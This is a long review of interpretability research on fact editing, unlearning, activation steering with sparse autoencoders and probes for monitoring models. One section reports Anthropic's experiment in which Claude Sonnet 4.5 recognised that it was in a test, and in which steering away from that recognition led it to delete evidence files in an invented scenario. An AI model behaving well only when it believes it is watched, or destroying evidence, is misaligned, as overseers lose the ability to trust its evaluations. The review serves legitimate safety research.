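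In *Causal information changes how we reason*, Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) asked 337 people to explain their choices on four questions about health and saving for retirement. People were right 62 per cent of the time with no extra information, 54 per cent with a text and 50 per cent with a diagram. The researchers had picked two of the four questions because information had harmed people's choices on them before, so the averages are weak evidence of how common such harm is.

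People's written explanations show that they combined the diagram with their own experience and tastes, and with guesses about what the person in the question would find easy. One thought a healthy diet was the hardest change to keep up, while another thought it was one of the easiest. A third, asked about a man with high blood pressure who was at risk of diabetes, rejected medication and wrote, "Frankly, I feel that we're overmedicating people". People who mentioned prior knowledge or experience tended to be right if they had no extra information, but not if they had a diagram.

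Among people who read a text, those whose beliefs partly matched it did worse, and those who disagreed with it entirely did better. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that reconciling two partly compatible accounts is harder than relying on one. That is plausible, but the study was exploratory and did not measure whether people's prior beliefs were true. People would count as disagreeing whether they ignored the text because they already knew better or out of stubbornness.

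### Feeling that one understands

Besides choosing badly, people risk being sure of a bad choice. In 2002 Leon Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to give a full step-by-step explanation and rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower, because many people discovered that they could not explain how the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for facts, such as the capitals of countries, and for procedures, such as how to bake biscuits. One reason may be that people can see a device's parts, such as the teeth and slider of a zip, and mistake this for being able to explain how it works.

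Other researchers have found the same illusion elsewhere, including, as Zheng and colleagues note, in people's understanding of mental disorders. It is less certain how the illusion affects what people do. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that people who tried to explain how a political policy would work felt they understood it less and took more moderate positions on it. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated these experiments in 2021 with about a thousand people. Trying to explain a policy again lowered people's sense of understanding, but it didn't make their positions less extreme.

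The illusion arises before people go into mechanistic detail and shrinks when they try to, though it is sometimes used as an argument against such detail. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, causal information did not always inflate confidence. On body weight, where the diagram made people less accurate, it also reduced the share who felt very confident from 83 to 70 per cent. On diabetes, where it made people without the disease more accurate, that share rose from 42 to 69 per cent. People's general opinion of their own knowledge did mislead them. Those who thought they knew more than others about personal finance scored no better on a test of it, and those who thought so about diabetes did slightly worse.

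Detail can still make an explanation seem better than it is. Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008) gave people short explanations of psychological findings, some sound and some circular, and added an irrelevant remark about the brain to half of them. Members of the public and students taking a neuroscience course found the circular explanations more satisfying with the remark than without it, but experts did not. Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues replicated the effect in 2015, and in 2016 Emily Hopkins and colleagues found a similar one in other sciences. People preferred explanations that mentioned a more fundamental science, such as chemistry in a biological explanation, even when the mention explained nothing further.

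Researchers reported a related effect in 2008, that a picture of a brain makes a scientific argument more convincing. When Robert Michael and colleagues repeated the experiment with nearly 2,000 people, the picture made little or no difference. All of these studies measured how good an explanation seemed, not what people did with it. The closest test of whether such explanations help people act is Kieras's lesson on imaginary physics, which gave people an impressive story about the weapon but didn't significantly help them fire it.

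### Watching a model make a mistake

Sometimes the system people want to understand is one that gives them advice. If they can see how a predictive model reaches its answer, they ought to be better at judging when to trust it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in experiments where 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The models made identical predictions, but only some people could see the calculation. The researchers also varied how many facts about an apartment the model used.

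People who saw a model's simple calculation were better at predicting its output, but no better at following the model when doing so would have helped them. They were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes.

For example, suppose a model adds $300,000 for every bathroom and badly overprices a tiny apartment that has three. A buyer who sees only the price and the description may wonder why so small a place has three bathrooms. A buyer who also sees the calculation has more to read, and checking it would only confirm that the sum is right, when the error is in applying the formula to this apartment at all. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think information overload was the likely cause of their result, which would fit Kleinberg and Marsh's finding that people struggle to pick out the part that matters.

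The result concerns simple models and non-experts, so it may not apply to an engineer who has studied one model for months. But Gagan Bansal and colleagues found a similar problem in 2021. When an AI system explained its recommendations, people became more likely to accept them, whether the recommendations were right or wrong.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Familiarity seems to explain only part of the pattern. Instruction helped with phasers and lettered variables and did harm with body weight, but Kleinberg and Marsh's short diagrams helped with body weight too, and Süß's and Berry and Broadbent's participants learned more about a system without controlling it better. Familiarity probably matters because people can confuse what they already know with the new information. They also do well on familiar questions before any instruction, and when 89 per cent already answer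 correctly, a diagram can lower that share much more than it can raise it.

The idea that people act better when the information closely fits the decision has better support, because researchers have varied the fit while keeping the task the same. Kieras did this with the control panel, and Kleinberg and Marsh did it by adding two factors or colouring part of a diagram. In both cases, people did better when they could go directly from the description to an action. Goode and Beckmann's 2010 study is compatible with this, although its participants did better with a full description than with a partial one. Every link in the system affected whether they reached the targets, so a partial description left out something they needed. Whether more detail helps or hurts therefore depends on its relevance to the decision, which is hard to judge for someone who doesn't yet understand the system.

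Feedback can help people who lack an accurate understanding of a system. People who had never seen the layout of the control panel caught up after a few rounds, and the sugar factory's managers improved without a theory. The people who advised Jane gave one answer and never learned what happened to her, so those who had misread the diagram or held wrong beliefs about dieting had no chance to discover their mistake.

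No experiment has varied familiarity, fit and feedback together. Researchers could ask people with and without diabetes to manage a simulated patient over many days. Each participant would get a short diagram, a full one or none, and only some would see the patient's blood sugar after each meal. If the full diagram led to worse decisions only among people who never saw the readings, the lack of a way to correct misreadings of the diagram would be a bigger problem than its detail.

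Feedback also has to concern the outcome people care about. Doctors who prescribed encainide could see the extra heartbeats disappear, but only a trial could show that the drug increased deaths.

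## Whether locating a mechanism in a language model helps to change it

Researchers can question a language model as soon as they change it, so they don't have to wait years for a trial to see the effect. They have used this to test the natural expectation that correcting a fact in a model should start with finding where the model stores it, just as a clerk has to find a customer's address card before correcting the address.

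### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, turned this expectation into a method. They worked mainly on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, which continues "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". To see which internal activity this depends on, they ran the model three times. In the first run they recorded every activation. In the second they added random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer. In the third they kept the noise but restored one activation, at one layer and one word, to its value from the first run. The effect of that activation is

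P(Seattle | noise, one activation restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

This procedure is called causal tracing. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the layers' MLP blocks, which process each position in the text separately. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the subject's name.

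Their editing method, ROME, treats a weight matrix W in one of these blocks as a memory that returns a value when it receives a key. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they first averaged the block's activity for "Space Needle" over many random contexts, which gave the key k. They then searched for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing what kind of thing it takes the Space Needle to be. Finally they replaced W with

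W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

where C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the name now retrieves Paris. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix and all keys have length 1, a key at right angles to k returns the same value as before. A key that overlaps with k by a tenth shifts by a tenth as much.

Meng and colleagues tried this on 7,500 false facts. The new answer became more probable than the old one in almost every case, and in 96 per cent of reworded prompts. For similar subjects, whose facts should not have changed, the model rated the true answer as more probable 75 per cent of the time, down from 78 per cent before any edit. Ordinary further training of one layer inserted the facts equally well but lowered that figure to 40 per cent. On average, edits to the middle layers, where tracing had found the strongest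 effects, carried over best to new wordings. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

### Editing where the fact is not

An average over many facts can hide what happens with each one. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, therefore took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, already knew. They traced each fact, then tried a ROME edit at nine different layers. They scored an edit by how much of the possible rise in the new answer's probability it achieved:

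(P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

Raising the false answer from 0.10 to 0.91, for example, scores 0.9.

ROME and its successor MEMIT edit layers 4 to 9. Tracing placed many facts outside those layers, but the edits still worked. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful on facts that tracing had located there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the tracing results and edit success were almost unrelated. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

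The 94.7 per cent is less informative than it sounds, because ROME scored above 96 per cent on average at every layer tested except the last, and most of the variation probably comes from failures there. Tracing could hardly improve on an edit that works at almost any layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods, and other goals such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than another 3.2 per cent of the variation. Of these goals, tracing helped most with forcing the model to give the right answer despite the noise, which copies the set-up of tracing itself and which nobody needs to do in practice.

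Hase and colleagues argue that this happens because each layer adds to the same running totals, so a change in one layer can override what several others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing shows where information about the fact passes during a normal run, but editing requires knowing where a change would alter the answer. Tracing did help in choosing which position in the prompt to edit, since ROME works better on average at the end of the subject's name, the position tracing had identified. Hase and colleagues warn that the results might differ for larger models and other kinds of knowledge.

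Later results are mixed. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up work that confirmed the finding on more models, and chooses layers by estimating how small changes to their weights would affect the old and new answers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared two models that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing closely matched the best layers to edit in one model (a correlation of 0.98) but much less well in the other (0.33), although three localisation methods agreed with each other on both. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that editing traced layers instead of the last three raised one measure of how well edits generalise from 70.9 to 75.0. However, the last layers are a weak baseline, and the matching measure of how well edits preserved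 other knowledge fell from 19.8 to 17.4.

Tracing can also locate the same fact in different layers. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced a model's knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. *Moir* (2026) reports that training Qwen3 to follow instructions moved the peak in its tracing results from layer 8 to layer 14. Someone editing a model could therefore pick the wrong layer by relying on a single wording, or on a trace made before further training, even if tracing were otherwise a good guide.

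### What a successful edit proves

Researchers also reason in the other direction, concluding that a component is responsible for a behaviour because editing the component changed the behaviour as expected. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this inference on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. They followed an earlier method, which selects the 16 heads whose activity best separates true answers from false ones and then shifts that activity in the truthful direction. This made the model's answers more truthful, while the same procedure on 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. By the usual standard, the selected heads seemed to be responsible for the model's truthfulness.

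Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best edit for a given set of heads. The best edit at the selected heads worked about as well as training across the whole model, but the best edit at random heads often did too. When they tested 24 random heads one at a time, five each matched the full training. None of the five was good at separating true answers from false ones.

A trained edit can evidently supply the new behaviour itself, much as the complicated translations that Sutter and colleagues built could supply the algorithm they were meant to detect. Wang and Veitch studied one behaviour in one small model, and the selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. Their example still shows that researchers can't determine where a behaviour comes from just by editing it successfully.

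Similarly, dye poured in anywhere upstream can turn the water at a river's mouth red, so red water there doesn't show where the river rises. If a factory is polluting the river, a filter at the mouth cleans the water there, but people who draw water between the factory and the filter still get the pollution, and people at the mouth get it again if the filter breaks. In a language model, the place where a behaviour can be changed may likewise differ from the place where the model produces it, and from the place where a change will last. Hase and colleagues, like Wang and Veitch, measured only whether the output changed, so location could still matter to someone who needs the change to last.

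### When other components take over

Lasting change matters most in unlearning, the removal of private or dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Disabling the components that supply the knowledge may not remove it, because other components may take over, as one muscle gene does for another in mice. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how a small version of GPT-2 completes sentences like the one about Anna, Ben and the milk. They found the attention heads that copy the right name into the answer and disabled them. The model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5 per cent, because other heads that had contributed little began to copy the name.

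Thomas McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that when they disabled one attention layer in a larger model, later layers compensated for part of the loss, which they called the Hydra effect. No parts of the model were disabled during training, so this self-repair was not a learned defence against damage.

Redundancy can also protect one behaviour and leave another exposed to the same edit. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find features in image classifiers, then weakened those features by permanently changing the weights. Weakening a "tower" feature made one classifier worse at recognising petrol pumps, some of which are tall columns, but hardly affected its accuracy on churches, probably because the classifier could still use features such as stained glass and steeples. Weakening the feature most specific to churches cut accuracy on churches almost to zero, with little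 effect on other classes. An adapted version of ROME achieved much the same without using the features, so they weren't necessary for that result.

### Making a model forget for good

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that understanding a mechanism can make a change last. Guo and colleagues distinguish the components that look up a fact from those that later turn it into an answer. They suspected that tracing mostly finds the second kind, because it measures effects on the answer. Editing those components would change the answer but leave the lookup intact.

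They tested this by changing the sports that three models, with 7 to 9 billion weights each, associated with 16 or 64 athletes. To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer. The layers where accuracy rose fastest were presumably adding that information. They then trained only those layers. For comparison, they also tried training the same number of weights chosen by tracing or at random, and training the whole model.

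When Guo and colleagues switched to multiple-choice questions, edits to the lookup layers carried over much better than edits based on tracing. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63 per cent of the forgotten information came back after edits based on tracing, compared with about 20 per cent after edits to the lookup layers. The classifiers could still recover nearly all the original sports from the early layers of the models edited by tracing, so those edits had mostly changed how the models used the stored information in their answers.

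The difference between 63 and 20 per cent comes from one task with three possible answers. When Guo and colleagues changed the facts about every athlete in a sport, retraining the model on half of the athletes also revealed the answers for the rest. When they changed more general facts, the original facts did not return under any of the methods. Their broader tests with reworded prompts do support editing the lookup layers. They also found that edits based on tracing were often no better than training the whole model, so a poor account of the mechanism was often no more useful than none.

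Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, tried to remove whole concepts, such as Harry Potter or guns. Their method, PISCES, selects sparse autoencoder features that promote words related to the concept, and a person checks the selection. It then finds the model's MLP weights that contain those features most strongly and edits them to reverse the features.

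Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared PISCES with four strong methods on eleven concepts, trying 100 settings of each method per concept. The table gives results as percentages of the original model's performance. The relearning column shows accuracy after retraining on text about the concept that contained none of the test answers. RMU and ELM are unlearning methods that rely on further training.

| Model and method | Accuracy on the concept | Accuracy on similar topics | Accuracy on the concept after relearning |
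|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 51.5 |
| Gemma 2, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 85.4 |
| Gemma 2, MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.1, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 93.2 |

Before relearning, PISCES was only slightly better than the best alternative at removing the concept. Its main advantage was that the removal lasted better through relearning, especially on Llama, where at least 93 per cent of the original accuracy returned after every other method. MEMIT's removal lasted as well on Gemma, but MEMIT did far more damage to similar topics. More than half of the original accuracy still came back after PISCES. The method also depends on good features. It worked well for golf and baseball, which had clear features, and less well for uranium.

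### When researchers know the right location

These experiments can't show whether better localisation would make forgetting more durable, because nobody knows where the models stored the knowledge. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this problem by choosing where to store it. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion weights on the personal details of 1,200 invented people, such as phone numbers and driver's licences. They set aside some of the weights for the experiment, divided the people into six groups, and let each group's details change only that group's own 5 per cent of those weights.

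Current unlearning methods usually stopped the models from revealing the details, but they changed many of the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the details back. When Boglioni and colleagues supplied the correct weights, even a simple method removed the details thoroughly and resisted these attacks. This is strong evidence that knowing the correct weights helps, but weaker evidence that looking for them in real models would, because facts learned in ordinary training may not stay within any small set of weights.

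Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, also planted facts in known places, but found that locating a fact accurately wasn't enough to choose an edit. Given one place that stored a fact and one that didn't, their localisation score would rank them correctly about 98 per cent of the time. Yet the place that stored the fact was the better one to edit for only 17 of 36 targets, about what chance would give. Editing through LoRA, a small set of extra weights added to the model, was better for 35 of the 36, wherever the fact was stored.

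The two studies evaluated edits differently. Qian and colleagues scored a model at the end of unlearning by how much it had forgotten minus the damage to other knowledge, while Boglioni and colleagues also tried to restore the forgotten knowledge. The best place to remove knowledge with little damage to other knowledge may differ from the best place to remove it permanently. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, describes experiments in which unlearning worked equally well on randomly chosen regions of a model, but these results also don't show how long each change would last under attack.

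Qian and colleagues propose choosing weights by the predicted effect of the actual edit. For each group of weights they calculate

score = (F − max(R, P, 0)) / (|N| + ε)

Here F is the predicted forgetting, R and P are the predicted damage to knowledge and behaviour that should stay, N is the general disturbance, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose editing one group would produce 5 units of forgetting and 4 of damage, and editing another would produce 3 and 0.5, each with a disturbance of 1. The scores are about 1 and 2.5, so the second group is the better choice, even though the first has more influence on the fact.

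On the LACUNA models, this approach, with a later check on whether to swap some of the weights, beat the selected baselines in all six comparisons under two unlearning procedures. Under a third procedure, several simpler ways of choosing weights did better. In a separate test, the sets of weights it chose for two procedures shared only about a quarter of their members. The best place to intervene thus depends on the unlearning procedure as well as on the fact to be unlearned. Computing the score requires access to the model's internals, but it provides structural knowledge about the effects of a change without explaining how the model recalls anything.

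Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. Barez and colleagues describe work by O'Brien and colleagues, who removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models remained resistant to acquiring the knowledge after 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such text. Developers don't need to locate the knowledge in the model to use this method, but they do need to train a new model, and a model with internet access might look the information up.

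### Damage to everything else

A lasting change can still harm the rest of the model. Barez and colleagues report that early editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT substantially damaged models' general abilities. Akshat Gupta and colleagues found in 2024 that as models were edited one fact after another, they forgot earlier edits and lost other skills, gradually at first and then abruptly.

Barez and colleagues conclude that two newer methods, AlphaEdit and the more recent CrispEdit, have largely reduced these side effects. AlphaEdit restricts each edit to directions that should leave the model's responses to a large sample of other knowledge unchanged. Its developers reported that adding this restriction improved most earlier editing methods by more than a third on average.

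Erasing a whole concept is a harder test, because the edit has to change every fact about it stored in the model. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues used MEMIT and AlphaEdit for this, Gemma's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell to about 57 per cent of its original level with either method. Llama's fell to 93 per cent with MEMIT and 81 per cent with AlphaEdit. PISCES kept the score at 97 per cent or more on both models. MEMIT and AlphaEdit were built to replace individual facts, so this doesn't contradict their results on that task, but a method that works for one kind of edit may not work for another.

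Editing one fact can also leave a model inconsistent or wrong about related facts. ROME changes an association in one direction only, so a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still name it as Seattle's famous landmark. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the edited model generated text saying he had invented the first vaccine. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests one reason consistent edits are hard to make. In GPT-J, formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule had their strongest effects in layers 2 to 4, and particular instances of the rule had theirs in layers 13 to 15. An edit in one place could therefore change how a model states a rule without changing how it applies the rule.

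Roi Cohen and colleagues tested this kind of consistency in 2023. If an edit gives someone a new brother, for instance, the model's answers about the rest of the family should also change. Edited models often failed to make these further changes. Stating the new fact in the prompt, a baseline that requires no locating and leaves the weights unchanged, gave the best results.

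## Whether detailed internal descriptions steer and monitor models better than simple methods

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, whereas prompting changes its input and editing changes its weights. Researchers can steer with a direction calculated from a few dozen examples, or with one of the thousands of labelled features in a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder gives a far more detailed description of what the network represents, so if such descriptions make intervention more effective, its features should steer better than the simple direction.

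### Two ways to find a direction

Suppose researchers want a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in whatever it writes. The simplest method, difference in means, averages the model's activations at one layer over a set of answers that mention the bridge, then subtracts the average over a set of its usual answers.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. If the averages are (5, 2, 7) with the bridge and (1, 2, 6) without it, the difference v is (4, 0, 1). If the model is then writing a soup recipe and its activations are (2, 3, 6), adding half of v changes them to (4, 3, 6.5). The later layers calculate from the new numbers, so the recipe may mention the bridge. The vector contains everything that differed between the two sets, so if the answers about the bridge were also more cheerful, the recipe may become more cheerful too.

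With a sparse autoencoder, nobody has to name the bridge in advance, because the dictionary of labelled features already exists. A researcher looks up the feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" and adds its direction d to the activations. Some researchers instead hold the feature at a fixed level α. If its current level is z, this amounts to

h′ = h + (α − z)d

With α = 10, researchers add 7d for a passage where the feature is at 3 and nothing for one where it is already at 10. Either way, they add a multiple of one direction, as they do with a difference in means. The methods differ mainly in how researchers obtain that direction.

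### The AxBench comparison

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods with prompting and further training, using 500 concepts and the 2- and 9-billion-weight versions of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. Each steered model answered instructions unrelated to the concept. Another language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, 0, 1 or 2 for following the instruction, and 0, 1 or 2 for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scored 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. Any zero made the overall score zero, so a model that only repeated "Golden Gate Bridge" would score zero for not following the instruction.

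Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. They tested a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations trained to distinguish the two kinds of text. They also tested their own method, ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction for both detection and steering.

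| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Further training with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did worse than the simpler difference in means on both tests, and prompting steered the models better than any other method. Prompting's steering score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while scores for the matching SAE features stayed below 0.2 on both. With every method, stronger steering made the models worse at following instructions.

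The concepts came from the autoencoders' own labels, so every concept had a matching feature. But an automatic process wrote those labels, and it tends to capture particular words and miss broader ideas. Wu and colleagues accept that this partly explains the poor scores. The detection test may also have been easy. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, probably because a language model wrote the test texts and tended to use the same telltale words.

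### Why a good detector can steer badly

The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Suppose activation A rises both when a text mentions the bridge and when its sentences are long, while activation B rises only when sentences are long. A − B is then a better detector than A, because the subtraction cancels the effect of sentence length. But steering along A − B also lowers B, which has nothing to do with the bridge. Steering along the difference in mean activations between texts that mention the bridge and texts that don't would change only A, provided the two groups have similar sentence lengths.

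*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) cites this problem, first described in brain imaging, as a reason to steer with the directions an autoencoder uses to rebuild activations rather than the weights it uses to detect features. The problem also helps explain why, in AxBench, choosing SAE features with labelled examples raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve their steering.

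### Better labels for the same features

Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that AxBench had underestimated SAE features because the features were poorly labeled. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, whose users tag each post with topics such as "baseball". They measured how well each feature's activity predicted each tag, heavily penalizing features that were also active in posts without it. They kept the best matches and used them to steer the larger Gemma model.

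On several forums, the relabelled features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but worse than prompting. This is the clearest 2026 result in favour of SAE steering. When Jørgensen and Hansen left out the one selection step that measured a feature's effect on the output, steering was only slightly worse, so in this case features that were good at recognising a topic did tend to produce it.

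The match with LoRA is less impressive than it sounds. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench instead of running LoRA on their own labels, some of which were probably easier, since prompting did better on them too. They also started from the features and kept topics that matched well, whereas a developer usually starts with a topic and needs a feature for it, which may not exist. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading autoencoder designs on artificial data built from known features. Three of them found only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, even though these three designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data.

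Steering with a well-chosen feature can also harm a model's other abilities. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that strengthening features involved in refusing dangerous requests made the model harder to trick, but worsened its performance on several unrelated benchmarks, even when the input was safe. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for research than in a finished product.

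Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) studied that kind of use in *From Attribution to Action*. They asked eight machine learning researchers and engineers to correct two faults in versions of CLIP: confusing objects with written labels, and tending to give women lower-status jobs than men, for instance by classifying a doctor as a nurse. The participants could see which SAE features had contributed to a wrong answer and turn them up or down. All eight corrected both faults in the examples they saw, including some who had not worked out what was wrong. They could see at once whether a change had worked, which probably helped. But several warned that a correction for one picture might not carry over to others or might cause new errors. The study did not compare steering with a simpler method of correction.

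### Detecting harmful requests

An operator monitoring a model may only need to detect something, not steer the model. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) help to recognise prompts from users who intend harm. They expected SAEs to be especially good with unfamiliar prompts, because a detector that uses only a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns than one that can use every activation.

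Researchers trained detectors of harmful prompts on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some of the harmful test prompts contained jailbreaks absent from the training data. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters. An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the test prompts, where 1 is perfect.

A detector that used a single SAE feature could not fit even the training prompts. One that used about twenty features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on new prompts than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE had lost some of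 the relevant information. The team also considered that "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model, in which case even a perfect SAE might do badly.

The features did help the team find a fault in its data. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so one of the features that best separated them from the harmful prompts was one that responded to question marks. The researchers thought they might never have noticed this without the autoencoder. They removed this and similar differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too, since it could otherwise have learned to rely on question marks.

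Simpler methods can sometimes find misleading patterns and poor data too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for both and got similar results without sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In their detection tests, SAEs occasionally performed better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team describes being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared when it tried harder to find a strong baseline.

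After these and other disappointing results, Smith and colleagues gave fundamental work on SAEs a lower priority, and the team later adopted its pragmatic approach. They still consider SAEs useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, where nobody yet knows what to train a probe to detect.

### Steering a model away from recognising a test

Interpretability researchers often cite a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a practical success for steering. Anthropic gave the model 100 invented scenarios in which it could misbehave. It behaved well in all of them, but in more than 80 per cent it also said that it seemed to be in a test. The results therefore did not show whether it would behave as well if it believed the situation was real.

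Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how researchers tried to suppress this recognition. They calculated four vectors from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", by subtracting the activations at the end of the second prompt from those at the end of the first. They also chose ten SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". They then steered against each direction in turn by subtracting it at every position in the text.

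All the directions made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave in up to 8 or 9 per cent of the scenarios, though most produced rates between 0 and 5 per cent. In one scenario, a company's AI system had been sharing confidential techniques with students and could delete the evidence during a maintenance window. The model normally refused to delete anything. When researchers steered it away from the idea of testing, it finished its routine work and then deleted the files.

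Steering against ten randomly chosen features caused no misbehaviour, so the results did not come merely from disturbing the model. The results varied by scenario, with misbehaviour rising from zero to a few per cent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research and staying at zero in scenarios about financial crime. Without steering, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the original scenarios and more than 40 per cent of the sabotage ones.

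The 8 or 9 per cent figure does not estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves outside tests. Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have impaired the model's reasoning, or that the vectors may have mixed recognition of a test with ideas about right and wrong. Recognising a test might also remind the model of its principles. Still, the experiment provides good evidence that some of the model's good behaviour depended on these internal representations, something its answers alone could not have established.

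Anthropic's steering experiment provides less support for detailed description. Steering worked with both vectors from pairs of short prompts and sparse autoencoder features, and Anthropic did not understand the mechanism behind the effect. The autoencoder was more useful for finding the problem, because it showed that features for fake or suspicious content had become more active in such scenarios during training. Anthropic compared the steered model with random steering and with other models, but not with a model that was only told the situation was real.

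The problem has continued in later models. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions much more often than earlier models that it is being tested, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. So far this has had only modest effects on its behaviour.

### Separating the estimate from the action

All of Anthropic's vectors made the model mention tests less, but only some changed what it did. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, September 2026) proposed measuring these two kinds of success separately. In its terms, an observer estimates something about a model from internal measurements, a controller uses the estimate to choose an action, and the intervention is the change the controller is allowed to make. In a heating system, the thermometer is the observer, the thermostat's rule is the controller, and switching on the boiler is the intervention.

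Each ObserverBench task fixes the model, the available measurements, the possible actions, the controller that chooses between them, and the loss, which measures how bad the outcome is. Researchers can then swap observers and report how accurate each one's estimates are and how much loss the resulting actions cause. If they also changed the controller, they could not tell which change caused a difference in loss.

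Erramilli first considers feedback, in which the controller repeatedly reads the estimate and makes a correction. The observer does not have to be right about everything. If an activation has three numbers and the controller can change only the first two, a mistake about the effect of the third does no harm, provided the estimate was right at the start. More generally, suppose the true quantity is b + β·h and the estimate is b̂ + β̂·h, and the controller can only push the activations h along a direction d. The estimate stays correct if it is correct at the start and

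(β − β̂)·d = 0

In this simple case, the condition specifies exactly how much detail an intervention needs. The observer must know the starting value and the effect of the available push, but does not need to be right about any other direction.

If the observer does not meet this condition, the true error after n corrections is

eₙ = pⁿê₀ − m − ρ(1 − pⁿ)ê₀

Here ê₀ is the observer's initial reported error, and p is the share of the reported error that remains after each correction. The initial mismatch m is the true value minus the estimate, and ρ is the fraction by which the target responds more strongly than the observer predicts.

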